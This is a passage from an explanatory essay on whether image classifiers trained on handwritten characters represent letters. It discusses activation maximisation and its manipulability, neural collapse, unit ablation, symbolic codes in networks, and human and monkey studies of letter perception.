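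Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, did something similar to a deep network trained on photographs, where no such fix is available. They took two existing units, one that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier that tells photographs from images under construction. They then added a few units that combine these three, so that the new output copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit when it is a constructed image. Activation maximisation therefore produces a picture of a doughnut for an output that responds only to feathers in photographs. Replacing the pictures for the whole last layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With another method, they gave all 512 units in a layer of a second network nearly the same picture without changing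 its accuracy.

In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024), Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues showed that the picture for an output of a digit classifier can also be swapped with little loss of accuracy.

Nobody has a reason to sabotage a research network that reads letters. Geirhos and colleagues accept that sabotage is often implausible, so they also checked an unaltered network. They built an image for each class and compared the activity it produced in every layer with the activity produced by real photographs of that class. By this measure, in the first two thirds of the layers, an image built for the cat class resembled cat photographs about as much as photographs of other things did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat also has different textures from a photograph. But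 the mismatch continued into layers that earlier researchers had described as responding to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should produce activity similar to that for a photograph of one.

They also proved that one can infer very little about a function from its highest and lowest points. For any network, another exists that has the same best and worst images, with the same scores, but responds so differently to other images that the pictures don't help predict its response to a new one. This is true even for a weighted sum of two or more pixels, where activation maximisation seemed to recover the weights exactly.

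The two results assume different limits on the image. Geirhos and colleagues let each pixel range from 0 to 1. Under that limit, one unit might have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two pixels, and another 0.1 and 0.9. Both units give their highest output, 1, when both pixels have full ink, and their lowest, 0, when the image is blank. But an image with full ink on the first pixel only produces 0.9 from one unit and 0.1 from the other. If the sum of the squared pixel values is fixed instead, the images that produce the highest outputs have pixels in the ratios 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, so they differ between the units. The picture's reliability therefore depends on which limit was used, and a viewer can't see that in the picture.

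Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these pictures to suggest ideas but not to confirm them, and always looking at real images as well. Bareeva and colleagues likewise suggest checking which real images excite a unit most, because these stayed largely the same in their altered networks. However, Szegedy and colleagues found that the test digits that most excited single units in a convolutional network formed orderly sets, such as digits with a round stroke at the bottom, but that the sets for random mixtures of units looked just as orderly. Even if the real images that most excited a unit were all a's, that would not show that the network uses that particular unit to represent the letter.

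### Three readings of a picture of an a

If an image built to excite the "a" output of a classifier trained on EMNIST Letters looks like a clear handwritten "a", training may have stored an "a" in the weights, or the penalty may have made the image look like one. Beckmann and colleagues offer a third explanation, that the search re-activates the network's habits of recognising the letter, which doesn't require a stored copy.

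Networks can store digits, as Baek and colleagues' harmonic network and the stored 1 that Pearce and colleagues found both show. In a more ordinary network, storage would be hard to reconcile with Nguyen and colleagues' results. If the output for 5 worked by comparing images with a stored 5, it is not clear why static would score so highly. However, their figures are probabilities, which can't go much higher than 99.99 per cent, so finding out whether real digits still score higher than static would require comparing the logits.

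There is better evidence that the penalty supplies much of the likeness. When Nguyen and colleagues built images by following the gradient in their photograph network, adding a penalty made the images more recognisable but slightly lowered the network's confidence in them. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new penalties because earlier pictures had been hard to recognise. The method in *VITAL* (2025) adjusts a constructed image so that the network's activity is closer to its activity for real images. People in two studies found the results easier to interpret, but some of what they recognised came from the real images.

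An older comparison shows the same thing within one network. Erhan and colleagues used a digit network that could also generate images, which let them picture the same hidden unit in two ways. Activation maximisation produced something like part of a digit. When they switched the unit on and generated images from the network, the average of those images was almost always shaped like a digit. They thought the part might be the more accurate picture of the unit, because all the other units had contributed to the whole digit.

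Still, a penalty that only favours smooth strokes doesn't distinguish an a from an o. If the same penalty produces an a for one output and an o for the other, the difference must come from the network. But a penalty learned from real letters can supply the shape of the letter itself. For the imagined network that distinguishes a from z only by a straight stroke along the top, a search confined to realistic a's and z's would draw a convincing a, even though the network contributed only the absence of that stroke.

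Beckmann and colleagues reach their reading through a theory of human imagination. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that mental images are faint copies of past perceptions. Jean-Paul Sartre objected that a mental image is something a person does, not an object kept in the mind. Beckmann and colleagues see a parallel in DeepDream, a program that alters random noise to raise an output of a photograph classifier. The weights that normally recognise a thing now help to produce an image of it. They suggest that a person who imagines something red may likewise reuse the process involved in seeing red, rather than look up a stored colour.

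Their main evidence is that mental images can be vague. Someone can picture the Pantheon without picturing a definite number of columns, or picture a friend from the front and the side at once. DeepDream's images are vague in similar ways, whereas a stored picture of the Pantheon would show a definite number of columns. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a blend of many stored copies of the letter a would also be vague and would mix several slants.

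The fooling images are a larger difficulty for Beckmann and colleagues. If re-activating habits of recognition were enough to produce a likeness, the searches on LeNet should have produced digits, but they produced static. People who can recognise an "a" don't see static when they imagine one, so the account needs something like a penalty too. This doesn't refute Beckmann and colleagues, who offer the parallel as a hypothesis and say that DeepDream shows only one way it might work.

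The search itself also cannot show whether a network has habits or a stored copy, because activation maximisation always runs the recognition weights in reverse. It would do so in the harmonic network, which has a picture of each digit in its weights, and in a network with no such pictures.

### Experiments that could separate them

The role of the penalty is the easiest to test. Researchers could keep one trained letter classifier and change the penalty, using none, then one for smoothness, then one learned from another alphabet. If the "a" appears only when the penalty comes from images of "a"s, the network didn't supply it. They could also keep the penalty and use an untrained network or one trained on random labels. If either produced a recognisable "a", it would have to come from the penalty.

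People who judge the pictures should not know which output they came from, because Nguyen and colleagues found that some of their images looked like the intended class once a viewer knew its name. Räz raises a harder problem, which is that the network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees an aeroplane. Erasing parts of the image built for the letter "a" could test for this. If the logit barely changes when the bowl is erased, the network is not responding to the bowl that a viewer sees.

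Telling whether a network stores a copy of a letter or has only habits of recognition requires looking at its weights as well. If the network stores an a, some set of weights should show it when drawn directly, without a search, and editing that picture should change the network's answers in a predictable way. The harmonic network would very likely pass this test for digits. A convolutional network like Nouri's, whose first layer has windows of nine pixels, has no obvious place to store such a picture. If it still produced good a's under a penalty that contains no information about letters, Beckmann and colleagues' reading would fit it better than storage.

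All the character experiments here used digits, which mostly avoid a complication found in EMNIST Letters. That dataset puts A and a in one class, so a search that ends with a perfect A misses the lowercase form. Erhan and colleagues suggested showing every picture that different random starts lead to, which is the minimum needed for merged letters.

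## Whether activity inside the network sorts into distinct letters

Activation maximisation finds one extreme image for each output, so it doesn't show whether a network treats ordinary a's alike. To test this, researchers run many real characters through the network and compare the hidden activity. They can then check whether some pattern of activity appears only for a's, whether the network's answer depends on it, and whether it is discrete or graded.

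### From one character to another in small steps

If the stroke on the right side of a handwritten "a" gradually shrinks until only an "o" remains, the network's printed answer has to switch at some point, but its scores needn't jump. For example, the logit for "a" could start 6 above the logit for "o" and fall steadily until it is 6 below, while the logits for all other letters stay far below both.

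| Position in the series | Logit for a minus logit for o | Probability of a | Printed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (an a) | 6 | 0.998 | a |
| One quarter | 3 | 0.95 | a |
| Halfway | 0 | 0.50 | tie |
| Three quarters | −3 | 0.05 | o |
| End (an o) | −6 | 0.002 | o |

The difference between the logits in this made-up series changes at a constant rate, but the probability stays near one, drops steeply and then stays near zero. Softmax produces that shape by itself, so evidence of a discrete code has to come from the hidden layers, not from a sudden change in the probability.

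Nobody seems to have published such measurements for a and o, but some exist for digits. *Categorical Perception* (2020) describes a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on all of MNIST. The researchers made series of images that changed gradually from one digit to another, such as from a 4 to a 9, and measured how much the activity in each layer changed between neighbouring images. If the code were discrete, the activity would stay constant along each series except for one jump.

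The activity changed at every stage, but it changed most around the point where the network's answer switched, and less within each digit. This effect appeared in all three layers and was stronger in the deeper ones. Psychologists call a similar effect in people categorical perception.

*Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) reports the same result for Fisher information, which measures how well the activity distinguishes an image from a slightly different one. Fisher information was also highest at the boundary between 4 and 9. The researchers made the intermediate images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Moving gradually from the numbers for the 4 to the numbers for the 9 gives images that all look like digits, whereas blending the pixels would have shown one digit laid over the other.

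By the discreteness test, the hidden code for these digits is graded, though it changes much faster in some places than in others. A series from "a" to "o" would probably give a similar result, since those letters are also easy to confuse.

### Neural collapse

For most images in a dataset, which are not halfway between two classes, long training can make the hidden activity within a class almost identical. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* and described it through four properties. All four concern the last hidden layer, where the activations for one image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit.

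1. The points for images of the same class move towards their average, the class mean, until the spread within a class is negligible compared with the distances between classes.
2. The class means spread out evenly. If an arrow runs from the average of all the class means to each class mean, the arrows all have the same length, and every pair forms the same angle, the widest possible for that number of classes.
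3. The weights from the last hidden layer to a class's output become proportional to that class's arrow.
4. The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

The angle follows from a short calculation. The arrows start from the average of the class means, so they add up to zero. If there are C arrows of length 1 and the cosine of the angle between any two is c, the squared length of their sum is

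C + C(C − 1)c = 0, which gives c = −1/(C − 1)

With two classes the cosine is −1, so the arrows point in opposite directions. With ten digits it is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees. With 26 letters and the same number of images for each, it is −1/25, or −0.04, an angle of about 92 degrees.

Suppose that in a layer of two units, two a's produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two o's produce (1, 3) and (1, 5). The class means are (4, 1) for a and (1, 4) for o, and their average is (2.5, 2.5). The arrow from that average to the mean for a is (1.5, −1.5), and the arrow to the mean for o is (−1.5, 1.5). Collapse would bring the two a's to a single point and the two o's to another. It would also give the a output a positive weight from the first unit and an equally large negative weight from the second.

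Papyan and colleagues trained three types of deep convolutional network on seven image datasets, including MNIST, from which they used 5,000 images of each digit. Training on MNIST ran for 350 passes through the images, continuing long after the networks had labelled practically every training image correctly. All four properties kept moving towards collapse during this late phase. Accuracy on new digits also rose, in the clearest case from 99.32 to 99.71 per cent, which reduced the errors in 10,000 images from 68 to 29.

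Full collapse would come close to passing the tests of activity and discreteness for the training images, because every a would produce the same pattern and each other letter would produce a clearly different one.

A calculation shows that it would also pass the test of dependence. Removing the part of the activity along the arrow for a gives an image of an a the same logit for all 26 letters, so the network can only guess. For an image of a b, the logit for b falls by only about 0.16 per cent, because the arrow for b is nearly at right angles to the one for a.

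But the arrangement contains very little information about letters. In a fully collapsed network, O is as far from Q as it is from X, although O and Q look much more alike. Removing O from the classes would change every cosine from −1/25 to −1/24, whatever the remaining letters looked like. Each letter's position depends only on how many others there are, which is an extreme version of Saussure's account.

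### How far the collapse goes

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that signs of collapse appear before the training error reaches zero and strengthen gradually afterwards, so a working letter classifier may stop well short of full collapse. Papyan and colleagues infer from the symmetry that every pair of classes should be equally easy to confuse, but Nouri's classifier confuses I and L far more often than any other pair.

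Those confusions were on new images, where the evidence for collapse is weaker. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs, and found that the activity did not collapse for the test images. In several experiments, more collapse on the training images went with worse results on new ones. However, in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) mention another group that found collapse in test images and even in new classes.

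The disagreement may partly be about how tight a group must be to count. Papyan and colleagues checked the fourth property on test images and found that the network's answer increasingly matched the nearest class mean. A new image of an "a" can land some distance from the other a's and still be closer to their mean than to any other letter's. That is enough for a correct answer, but grouping of this kind is a matter of degree.

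A tight group of a's in the training set doesn't show that the network has found anything the a's have in common, because networks can also group images by random labels. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained networks of different sizes. The larger networks memorised the labels, and their last-layer activity also collapsed, so that photographs of cats, trucks and ships with the same random label ended up close together.

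Zhu and colleagues also explain the collapse mathematically. They ignore the images and treat the last hidden activations as numbers that training can set freely. For cross-entropy with a penalty on large values, they prove that the best solutions are all collapsed arrangements, and that there are no worse solutions where training should get permanently stuck. Training is therefore likely to produce a collapsed arrangement in a network with enough weights to give each training image any activations.

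In experiments on MNIST, three different training procedures all led to collapse but gave different accuracies on new images. Judging whether a group corresponds to a letter therefore requires checking whether new a's produce activity close to that of the training a's. If they do, the group must reflect something the images share, though this could still be a shortcut.

### Groups inside a merged class

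EMNIST Letters gives A and a the same label, so full collapse would put both letters at the same point. Yang and colleagues used photographs to test what happens to such mixed classes. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a network on only the five merged labels.

By the usual measures, the network's activity collapsed into five groups. But each group contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes, even though the network had never received a label separating airplanes from dogs. The activity had formed ten groups early in training, and these later merged into five. The smaller groups were still present after 1,000 passes through the data.

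To measure how much information had survived, the researchers had a program split each of the five groups in two without using the original labels. They then trained a simple classifier on the hidden activity to reproduce this split. It sorted new photographs into the ten original classes with over 93 per cent accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. (The program could not know which half was airplanes and which was dogs, so the researchers used the matching that gave the highest score.)

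When Yang and colleagues randomly split each class in two, the network eventually formed 20 groups, but the two halves of each class stayed closer to each other than to other classes. The arrangement therefore depended on both the labels and how the images looked.

Whether merged classes separate inside the network also depends on how different they look. In another dataset, whose broader classes group things that naturally belong together, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed, while both separated from buses and trains. Capital and lower-case C would probably stay mixed too, because EMNIST's preparation removes most of the difference in size. A and a look so different that they seem likely to form separate groups. If those groups persisted in the hidden layer, it would contain something closer to two allographs than to one letter, and the output layer would finish joining them.

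This prediction is based on results from photographs, and it may depend on the type of network. Yang and colleagues found the smaller groups in two types of network but not in a third, called VGG, and the groups were clearer with some training settings than with others. The test would be easy to repeat with letters, because researchers could check the result against the separate labels for A and a in the full EMNIST collection.

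### Single units and directions

Neural collapse describes an arrangement of points, and rotating the whole arrangement changes none of its four properties. Finding neural collapse therefore can't show whether any single unit stands for a letter, because the a's could differ from other letters in one unit or in all 256.

In the made-up code, whose four units respond to a loop, a left stroke, a right stroke and a tail, no unit responds only to the letter a. But subtracting the tail unit's activation from the right-stroke unit's gives 1 for a, 0 for o, q and b, and −1 for p. A weighted sum like this is called a direction because it measures how far the activity extends along one line through the space of possible activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats directions as the normal way networks represent features.

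Any accurate letter classifier has a direction for the letter "a" in its last hidden layer, because the weights leading to the "a" output define one. If we already know the network is accurate, we learn little by finding this direction. A more interesting question is whether directions that coincide with single units are special in any way.

Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random mixtures of units and found no sign that the single units were easier to interpret. The images that most activated a single unit tended to share a stroke rather than show the same digit, while all the images shown for one of the mixtures were 2s. The researchers judged this by eye from a few examples, so it is weak evidence about how many units respond to just one digit.

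### Switching units off

Ablation tests whether the answer depends on a unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, first scored how selective each unit in a digit network was. They compared its average activation for its favourite digit, m, with its average for all the others, r:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

A unit that averages 0.9 for one digit and 0.1 for the others scores 0.8, and a unit that responds to only one digit scores 1. The researchers then fixed the units' activations at zero, one at a time, and measured how much the error on test images rose.

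A unit's selectivity for one digit was almost unrelated to how much damage removing it did (a correlation of 0.095), and removing a highly selective unit often made hardly any difference. If the network relied on units that stand for single digits, removing the most selective ones should have done the most damage. In a network for CIFAR-10, the more selective units were less important, mainly because of a pattern in the early layers.

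The selectivity score misses units that carry a little information about every digit, but Morcos and colleagues got similar results with a measure that includes that information. They also measured error over all ten digits together, which is a bigger problem for the question of letters. A unit that matters only for 5s affects about a tenth of the images, so it could seem less important than a unit that helps slightly with every digit.

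Removing one unit can also mislead because other units may do the same job. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, give this as a possible reason earlier studies disagreed. When another group removed several units together, the results suggested selectivity was mildly useful after all.

Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training error that discourages selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from their results that networks don't need to learn selective units and sometimes work worse with them. This is better evidence than ablation against the idea that recognition needs a unit for each class, because it tests whether a network can learn without such units, though it doesn't show that a network never uses them.

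*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective units matter during the first passes through the data. It also describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which encouraging selectivity made networks more resistant to adversarial changes, while discouraging it made them more resistant to natural disturbances. So a unit that responds mostly to a's might help a network learn the letter but not be needed afterward.

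Ablation can also distinguish networks that score alike on measures of neural collapse. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with either real or random labels, then removed more and more units. Accuracy on the training images fell much faster in the networks trained on random labels. The researchers attribute this to memorisation taking up more of a network's capacity, which makes each ablation more likely to remove a unit the network depends on. A letter classifier that keeps working after losing many units is therefore more likely to have learned a shared pattern, though that pattern may not be the letter.

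### Giving each digit its own unit

A network can have a unit for each class, although ordinary training doesn't have to produce one. Zhu and colleagues trained a digit network whose output weights they chose in advance and kept fixed throughout training. Each digit's output had a positive weight from one unit of the last hidden layer and small, equal negative weights from the nine units that belonged to the other digits. The earlier layers learned to produce activity that matched these weights, and the network was as accurate as one that learned its output weights. If the collapse was complete, each of those ten units was more active for its own digit than for any other.

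A hobby project did something similar with an autoencoder that compresses each MNIST image into only ten numbers, one for each digit. The programmer used gradient routing, which controls the paths that training corrections take through the network. When the training image was a 5, the error could change the encoding layers only through the number reserved for 5s. The programmer also kept the ten numbers from going negative, because in an earlier version a negative number had sometimes meant more of a digit.

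The training error measured only how well the network rebuilt the images and whether the ten numbers stayed within a normal range. It did not depend on whether the correct digit's number was the largest, but picking the largest still identified 92.58 per cent of digits correctly. In the demonstration, moving a slider for one of the numbers changes the rebuilt image. The rebuilt images are not very good, and the programmer trained the network several times before getting a version that worked well enough to show.

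This is a localist code in a hidden layer, and it largely passes the test of activity. But the numbers are still graded, and the programmer used the labels to assign each number to a digit. This example shows that such a code is possible, but it doesn't show that a network trained in the usual way would develop one.

### Letters as symbols in other networks

The evidence of discrete structure is much stronger in networks that receive letters as symbols. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks on lists of one to six capital letters. The networks had to copy a list, reverse it, or take letters alternately from its two ends. The networks' hidden activity is continuous, but the researchers suspected that it was equivalent to a list of symbols.

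To test this, the researchers gave each letter a fixed set of numbers and each position in the list another. A formula multiplies each letter's numbers by those for its position, adds up the results for the whole list, and converts the total into a code the same size as the network's hidden activity. The researchers fitted the formula to a trained network's hidden activity, then replaced that activity with the formula's output and let the rest of the network continue.

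The networks still answered correctly almost every time when the formula recorded each letter's position from both ends of the list. Average accuracy was above 99 per cent in all but one combination of network type and task, and 97.3 per cent in that one. Accuracy was poor when the formula recorded which letters were present but not their positions. The researchers also edited the activity for Q, M, Z by subtracting the part for Z in third place and adding the part for U in third place. The network then behaved as if it had received Q, M, U.

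They tested fully connected networks, recurrent networks (which read a list one item at a time), and two kinds of transformer, the design behind most language models. They then applied the method to seven language models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 3. In one of these, GPT-OSS, they made 31 kinds of edit during tasks such as arithmetic and grammar. On average, the edits had the intended effect about 90 per cent of the time.

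These results count against Beckmann and colleagues' general doubt that trained networks contain anything like symbols. They are also relevant to the comparison with a Turing machine, because a code made of continuous numbers can function as separate symbols. But none of the networks classified images. Each received Q already identified as Q, much as NETtalk received a separate input for each letter, so the experiment doesn't show how a network could get from pixels to a symbol.

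For a classifier that sees one character at a time, the formula would have only one position to fill, so it would predict a single fixed pattern for every a. This is the first property of neural collapse, and Zhu and colleagues found that property even with random labels. The method could show more in a network that reads images of whole words. Researchers could check whether the handwritten a in "cat" and the one in "bag" contribute the same code, and whether replacing that code with the code for o changes the word the network reads.

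## Whether the network's letter holds across case, font and task

Psychologists call a code that is the same for a letter whatever its case, font or size an abstract letter identity. Experiments suggest that skilled readers have such codes. A classifier trained to give A and a the same label might have them too, or it might just have learned to give two unrelated shapes the same label.

### Evidence from readers

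Polk and Farah (1994), in *A Simple Co-Occurrence Explanation for the Development of Abstract Letter Identities*, describe a 1984 experiment in which people judged whether two letter strings were physically the same. People were less efficient at telling HILE from hile than HILE from hyle. All three strings sound alike, so sound can't explain the difference. The likely reason is that people registered that HILE and hile contain the same letters, even though the task was only about appearance.

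People also tend to undercount repeated letters, so D D D D seems to have fewer letters than G B U F. In a 1989 study, people counting a's and e's made more mistakes when the capital and lower-case forms of a letter appeared together than when each letter appeared once. A and a look quite different, so the repeated letter, rather than a repeated shape, must have caused the confusion.

Brain scans support the same conclusion. In people who can read, a region on the underside of the left hemisphere, called the visual word form area, responds strongly to writing. Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, cite studies in which this region's response to a word stayed much the same when the word's case or position in the visual field changed. The region responded differently to the anagrams RANGE and ANGER, so its response depends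 on the order of the letters as well as which ones are present.

Those studies used whole words. Dufor and Rapp (2013), in *Letter representations in writing*, looked for codes for single letters, though in people who were writing rather than reading. Activity in a brain region usually falls when the same thing is repeated and recovers when something the region represents changes. Ten people in a scanner wrote one letter three times and then a final letter, which could differ in several ways. Going from s to S changes only the case, d to D changes the case and shape, and d to g changes the letter and shape.

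The response in part of the left fusiform gyrus, where the visual word form area also lies, recovered when the letter changed. Responses in the upper part of the left frontal lobe recovered when the shape changed. No region's response recovered specifically for case, but a study of ten people could easily miss one. The shape changed every time the letter did but in only half of the comparison trials, so the study can't completely separate the effects of letter and shape.

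### How A and a could come to share a code

Writing is too recent for people to have evolved a code for letters, so they must learn it. Polk and Farah suggest that they learn it from words. Readers see both "cap" and "CAP", and because c and p look much like C and P, a and A repeatedly appear in similar surroundings.

The model has 26 input units, one for each visual shape, and 169 output units in a 13 by 13 square. C and c share an input unit because they look alike, but A and a have separate units. Each output unit excites its neighbours and inhibits units further away, so the activity settles into a cluster.

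When "cap" first appears, the random starting weights determine where the cluster forms. The model then applies a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active and weakens it when only one is. This strengthens the connections from c, a and p to the cluster. When "CAP" appears, C and P activate the same cluster through the input units they share with c and p. A initially activates other output units, but the cluster suppresses them, and the rule then strengthens the connections from A to the cluster. From then on, a and A tend to activate nearby units.

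The same rule keeps most letters apart. When "dog" activates a different cluster, the connections from its letters to the "cap" cluster weaken. The shapes a and A appear in many different words, which pushes them apart too, but the output layer doesn't have room to keep every pair of shapes far apart. Polk and Farah expect the layer to put the shapes with the most similar surroundings close together, and those are usually two forms of one letter.

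One experiment used a random sequence of 36 three-letter words, made up of 12 words in capitals and the same 12 twice in lower case. Each word contained one of three letters whose capital and lower-case forms had separate input units. After training without labels, the network produced virtually identical output patterns for the two forms of each letter, and different patterns for the three letters.

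The simulation shows that the mechanism can work in favourable conditions. Polk and Farah decided in advance which shapes look alike, and no word contained more than one letter whose upper- and lower-case forms look different, as those of A do. They count eight such letters in English (A, B, D, E, G, N, Q and R). The word "read" consists entirely of them, so the letters around the A in READ would not look like those around the a in "read". Polk and Farah argue that such words are the exception, but their simulation leaves them out.

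### What a classifier of single characters lacks

A classifier trained on EMNIST sees one character at a time, so it cannot learn from surrounding letters. Only the shared class number in EMNIST Letters links A with a.

If an engineer put A in the same class as b, the network would learn that pairing just as it learns to pair A with a. Polk and Farah's model would be unlikely to do so, because A and b rarely appear in similar contexts. Its code for a depends partly on how people use the letter in words, so it comes closer to representing the letter as an abstract type.

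Surrounding letters can also determine which letter a shape is read as. Oliver Selfridge, who designed Pandemonium, published an example in the 1950s with the words THE and CAT. The middle character has the same shape in both words, like an H whose sides lean towards each other without meeting. Most people effortlessly read it as an H in THE and an A in CAT.

A classifier given only this character must give the same answer both times, so it gets one of the words wrong. If it were trained on equal numbers of H's and A's with this shape, the best it could do is give each letter a probability of 0.5, as with the stroke that could be I or L.

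A program could choose between H and A by combining this output with information about words, but that information would come from outside the classifier. Suppose H is 99 times as likely as A between T and E, and A is 99 times as likely as H between C and T. The program would then raise the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.99 in the first word, and the probability of A by the same amount in the second.

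I think the classifier is right to give each letter 0.5, because the shape is equally likely to be either one. But then its class for H is a class of shapes. If a letter is instead an abstract type with a role in writing, the character in THE is an H, and the classifier cannot represent that from its input.

### Networks that read whole words

Agrawal and Dehaene trained networks on letters within words. They took a convolutional network trained on photographs of 1,000 kinds of things and retrained it to recognise these and 1,000 written words, which varied in case, size and position. The training images used Arial and Times New Roman, and the test images used Comic Sans, Courier and Calibri. The networks identified 87.5 per cent of the English test images and 88.2 per cent of the French ones, so word recognition carried over fairly well to new fonts.

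Before learning to read, a network had about four units in its last hidden layer that responded much more to words than to faces, houses, bodies and tools. Afterwards it had 40 to 100. The researchers examined these units most closely in the French networks. They described each word by 208 numbers, one for each combination of 26 letters and 8 positions, set to 1 if the word had that letter in that position and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum of these numbers predicted much of each unit's activity. The prediction was best when they counted positions from both ends of the word, as McCoy and colleagues also found for networks that received letters as symbols.

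To distinguish a letter's place in the word from its place in the image, researchers made strings such as xoxx, in which o stood for a unit's preferred letter and x for its least preferred one. They moved the o within the string and the string within the image. In the last hidden layer, 83.1 per cent of the units they tested responded to a letter at a particular place in the string, wherever the string was, and 3.4 per cent depended on the letter's place in the image.

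Units in the earlier layers show how the network does this. Some respond to a letter with a blank space beside it, which usually means it is the first or last letter of a word. When the researchers put spaces between all the letters, these units also responded to letters in the middle. Units in later layers combined several such signals and still responded to the correct place in these spaced-out strings.

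This is better evidence of a letter code than anything from single-character classifiers, because the networks were trained with labels only for whole words, and those labels did not indicate that CAP and CAT share two letters. But the code is distributed. Most units responded to one or several letters at certain positions, and Agrawal and Dehaene note that a unit that responds most strongly to O might also respond to a picture of a ball. They say they have not found "grandmother cells", single units that each stand for one letter. They also did not remove units to test whether recognising a particular letter depended on them.

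The evidence about case is also incomplete. The networks saw letters in the contexts that Polk and Farah consider important, and "cap" and "CAP" had the same label. But the 208 numbers don't distinguish a from A, so they can't show whether the same units respond to both. The networks could keep the two shapes separate and join them only when identifying the word. Researchers could test this by measuring how the units that respond most to a respond to A.

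A network of this kind might read Selfridge's example correctly without identifying the middle letter. T at the start and E at the end favour the output for THE, and TAE has no competing output if it is not among the 1,000 words. Signals in these networks travel only from the image towards the output, so recognising the word couldn't change the activity of the units that respond to H and A.

### Separating the letter from its position

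A reader who knows A and B can read a string in which B appears in a new position. Agrawal and Dehaene's networks can't easily show this ability, because they have outputs only for the words they learned. *Disentanglement and Compositionality of Letter Identity and Letter Position* (Bianchi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limit by using variational autoencoders, which rebuild an image from a compressed list of numbers. Many of these autoencoders were also trained with a penalty that favors encoding a separate property of the image in each number.

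The images contained all 62 strings of one to five letters that can be made from capital A and B in Arial. The researchers left some images out of training, then tested the networks on rebuilding them. They used a separate classifier to check whether each rebuilt image still showed the correct string.

Most of the best networks could rebuild strings at places in the image where no training string had appeared, with average accuracy above 90 per cent. They did much worse with new combinations of letter and position in the string. When no training string had a B in fifth position, the networks often drew an A there instead. When they had seen no strings of five letters, they often drew only four. The researchers changed the compressed numbers one at a time in one of the best networks, and found none that controlled a letter's identity independently of its position.

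The test is harder than it looks because, with only two letters, leaving out every string with B in fifth position means that every five-letter string in training ends in A. Nothing in those images suggests that the last letter can vary. Human readers would find the task trivial because they already know from thousands of words that letters can change places. A fairer test would use more letters and leave out only one at a given position, so that the others still vary there. The result shows that these networks did not learn to represent letters separately from their positions when trained on this small set of strings. It doesn't conflict with the more letter-like units that Agrawal and Dehaene found after training on 1,000 words.

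### Letter codes in animals and networks that can't read

Some features of a letter code can appear without any knowledge of letters. In *A separable neural code in monkey IT enables perfect CAPTCHA decoding*, Katti and Arun (2022) recorded 139 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects. The two monkeys they recorded from were looking at distorted strings like the CAPTCHAs that websites use to block automated programs. The monkeys had learned to keep their eyes on the images but had not learned to tell the characters apart.

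The researchers found that a neuron's response to a distorted character was close to a product of separate factors for the character, its position and the distortion. Its response to a string was close to a weighted sum of its responses to the single characters.

Suppose a neuron fires 10 times for a clear g and 4 times for a clear s. If a distortion halves both responses, the neuron fires 5 times and 2 times, so it still responds two and a half times as strongly to g. If the distortion subtracted 3 from both, the neuron would fire 7 times and 1 time, and so respond seven times as strongly to g. With the product rule, another part of the brain could read the neuron's preference in the same way for clear and distorted characters.

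For single neurons, the evidence for these exact rules is slight. Among the most reliable neurons, the product rule's predictions for single characters correlated with the actual responses at 0.48, compared with 0.47 for a sum. But when the researchers used the predicted activity of all the neurons to identify characters, the product rule gave about 25 per cent higher accuracy than the sum. The "perfect" decoding in the paper's title comes from a simulation of 1,000 artificial neurons that followed the rules. A program using the real neurons' responses identified 29 per cent of characters correctly, compared with 11 per cent expected from guessing.

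Katti and Arun then showed the same strings to four networks. One had learned to recognise objects in photographs, and the others had learned to name each character in a word, list the letter combinations in it, or identify the whole word. The two rules described all four better than the alternatives, and described the whole-word network best. A simple classifier identified 74 per cent of characters from the object network's hidden activity, and 92, 93 and 95 per cent from that of the other three.

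Training on text strengthened the two rules, but monkeys and an object network also followed them, so following the rules doesn't show that something represents letters as letters. The experiment also used only eight characters in one font, each in a single form (a was always lower case and T always a capital), so it doesn't test whether the code holds across different forms of the same letter.

Janini, Hamblin and colleagues (2022), in *General object-based features account for letter perception*, asked whether people perceive letters through features learned for reading or through features used for all objects. They first measured how similar letters look to people. In one experiment, 222 people searched for one letter among five copies of another, which takes longer when the two letters are more similar. The experiment covered every pair of lower-case letters in 20 fonts. In a second experiment,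 517 people decided as quickly as possible whether a letter was a particular target, such as *a*, and the researchers measured how long they took to reject the other letters.

The researchers compared these results with two networks of the same design, one trained on photographs of objects and the other on letters. The letter images came from 2,344 fonts and from EMNIST, and the letter network labelled 95.2 per cent of its test images correctly. In each layer, they measured how much the activity differed between each pair of letters, then ranked the pairs from most to least similar.

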